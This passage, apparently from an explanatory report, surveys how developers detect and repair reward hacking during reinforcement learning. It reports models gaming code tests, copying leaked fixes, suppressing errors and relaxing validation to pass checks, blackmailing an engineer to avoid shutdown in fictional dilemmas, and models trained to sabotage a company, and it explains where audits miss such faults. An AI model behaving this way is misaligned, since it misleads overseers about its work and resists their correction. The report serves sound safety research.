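They then trained ordinary policies on the reward multiplied by *A*^γ, where γ controls how strongly the method penalises suspicious answers. Llama-3.1-8B gamed code tests in 57% of cases after training without a defence and in 18% after training with this one. Retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's discoveries reduced the rate only to 32%. The researchers think that a policy can eventually learn to get around a one-time repair. The rate before reinforcement learning was 4%, so even the best defence did not prevent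 all of the increase.

This formula is a fairer test of the pencil-and-paper check because the paper doesn't report an exploit that depends on it. Like the length factor in GR³, *A*^γ works only if rewards aren't negative. With γ at 2, a bad answer's reward of −2 would become −1.62 if *A* is 0.9 but −0.08 if *A* is 0.2, so looking more like an exploit would raise the answer's reward. The scores in the paper are around 0.9, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1, where this can't happen.

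The search needs access to the internal activity of a reward model that doesn't change during training, and it can't find mistakes in the human preferences that the reward model learned from. It may also find few exploits because it searches poorly. When the researchers trained the Hacker on the multiplied reward, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because good answers also score highly on that reward. A developer might mistake this drop for evidence that the repaired reward is safer.

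### Searching the training environment

When a mechanical check grades the work, there is no reward model to probe, so developers have to examine the environment. In some of Xiaomi's tasks, an agent must repair a bug in an old version of a program. MiMo sometimes looked up the published repair instead, for example by installing a newer version of the program and copying from it.

The developers removed build logs, compiled files and later entries in each project's history, and restricted network access. They then had a "hack agent" search for remaining leaks, guided by examples of earlier cheating. It found many ways to cheat that they hadn't seen during training. They kept closing the leaks it found and running it again until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

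They still checked rollouts during training. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout, and a grader set the reward for those rollouts to zero. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so 2% would be about 500 rollouts per step. The figure reflects all the defences together, including examples of corrected cheating in earlier training, so it doesn't show how much the hack agent contributed. It also leaves out any cheating the grader failed to confirm.

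A search for leaked solutions will miss exploits that don't need a leak. Separate audits at Xiaomi found that models trained without the grader increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation and changed settings to suit the evaluation. These changes made the code more likely to pass the tests but harder to maintain. The grader discouraged such changes by comparing successful rollouts and reinforcing the better ones more strongly.

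Xiaomi also used a form of paired testing on the tasks themselves. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent judged the solutions against the written requirements. If a wrong solution passed, the tests might be too loose, and if a correct one failed, they might be too strict. A repair that only tightens loose tests could easily make them too strict.

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) shows what can happen when developers find leaks late. In an early training run, the model used exposed solutions in 12.33% of all rollouts on tasks that involved adding features to software, and in 42.84% of the rollouts that earned a reward. The second figure matters more because training reinforces rewarded rollouts. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from changes.

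### How long to run a trial

A short training run can reveal faults that no formula predicts, but only if it lasts long enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on office tasks graded partly by a language model. At step 93, one rollout earned the full reward even though the software had rejected 90 malformed tool calls over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office rollouts used for training contained malformed calls, and the reward collapsed. The researchers tried three repairs, each time restarting from an earlier copy of the model and keeping the previous safeguards.

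| Repair | Restarted from step | Next collapse | Steps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct 0.1 for each malformed call, down to a minimum reward of 0 | 70 | 146 | 76 |
| Halve the response budget and allow 50 turns instead of 150 | 130 | 187 | 57 |
| End the rollout with no reward at the first malformed call | 170 | None by step 270 | At least 100 |

All three repairs would have passed a 50-step trial, although two of them later failed. The last repair has held the longest, at 100 steps, but that is not much more than the 76 steps one of the failed repairs lasted.

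Because some faults appear in only a fraction of runs, developers also need to repeat the trial with different random seeds. If a fault appears in 40% of runs, as cheating did under Wong and colleagues' perfect screening, a developer who does three runs has about a 22% chance of missing it. Six runs reduce that chance to below 5%. Only 12 of their 670 runs collapsed into empty answers or similar output. At that rate, a developer would need about 166 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a collapse. Short trials are therefore best suited to faults that are common and appear early.

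### When an audit becomes a target

Developers use audit results to choose and adjust their repairs, so an audit can become a proxy that developers learn to satisfy, even if no model trains on it. Suppose ten repairs each leave a fault on 10% of prompts, and a developer tests each one on a different set of 100. The measured fault rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the lowest would typically be between 5% and 6%. On fresh prompts, that repair's fault rate would return to about 10%.

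Using more prompts reduces this error, but it doesn't help if the repair works only on the kind of case in the audit. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, show how large that problem can be. In earlier tests at Anthropic, some models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate responses that avoided the unethical option.

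| Training examples | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, behaving well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, behaving well and explaining the ethical reasons | 3% |
| The same approach with about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | About 1% |

The last two datasets did equally well on this test. But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which the researchers had not designed the training data to resemble. The model trained on advice did best overall, with only 3 million tokens of training text compared with about 85 million.

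Kutasov and colleagues call training on similar scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. They report the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Developers can reserve some tests for judging a finished repair. The separate audits worked well here because they covered situations that differed from the training data. If the researchers had held back some of their own generated scenarios, the model would probably have passed, because those scenarios resembled its training data.

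Held-back tests also become less useful each time developers reject a repair because of one, since the result influences what they try next. Publishing a test is another risk, because descriptions of it may end up in later models' training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on models whose initial training came before the blackmail scenario was public.

Some faults will escape even a well-protected set of tests. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude developed methods for repairing other alignment faults. Anthropic's researchers rejected a method only if it damaged one of a limited set of capabilities chosen in advance. They acknowledge that the accepted methods may have damaged other capabilities, and that some faults are too rare or too recent for any benchmark to cover. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive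 extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is when a displaced exploit would be likely to appear.

### How often audits find faults

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, and three discovered it. The planted fault was itself a kind of reward hacking, because the researchers had first taught the model about errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit them.

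In January 2026, Anthropic reported a test of the audits it runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, which made them easier to catch.

These are good results, but the samples are small. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20.

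Both experiments also measure detection of an existing fault that researchers chose. A second-order exploit arises by accident, and may not exist until a mitigation has been in use for many training steps. Neither experiment measures how often an audit predicts such a fault.

Developers could measure how well they predict faults by listing the ones they expect before each training run and comparing the list with what happens. They would need to count false warnings as well as missed faults, because a long enough list would contain almost every fault that later appeared.
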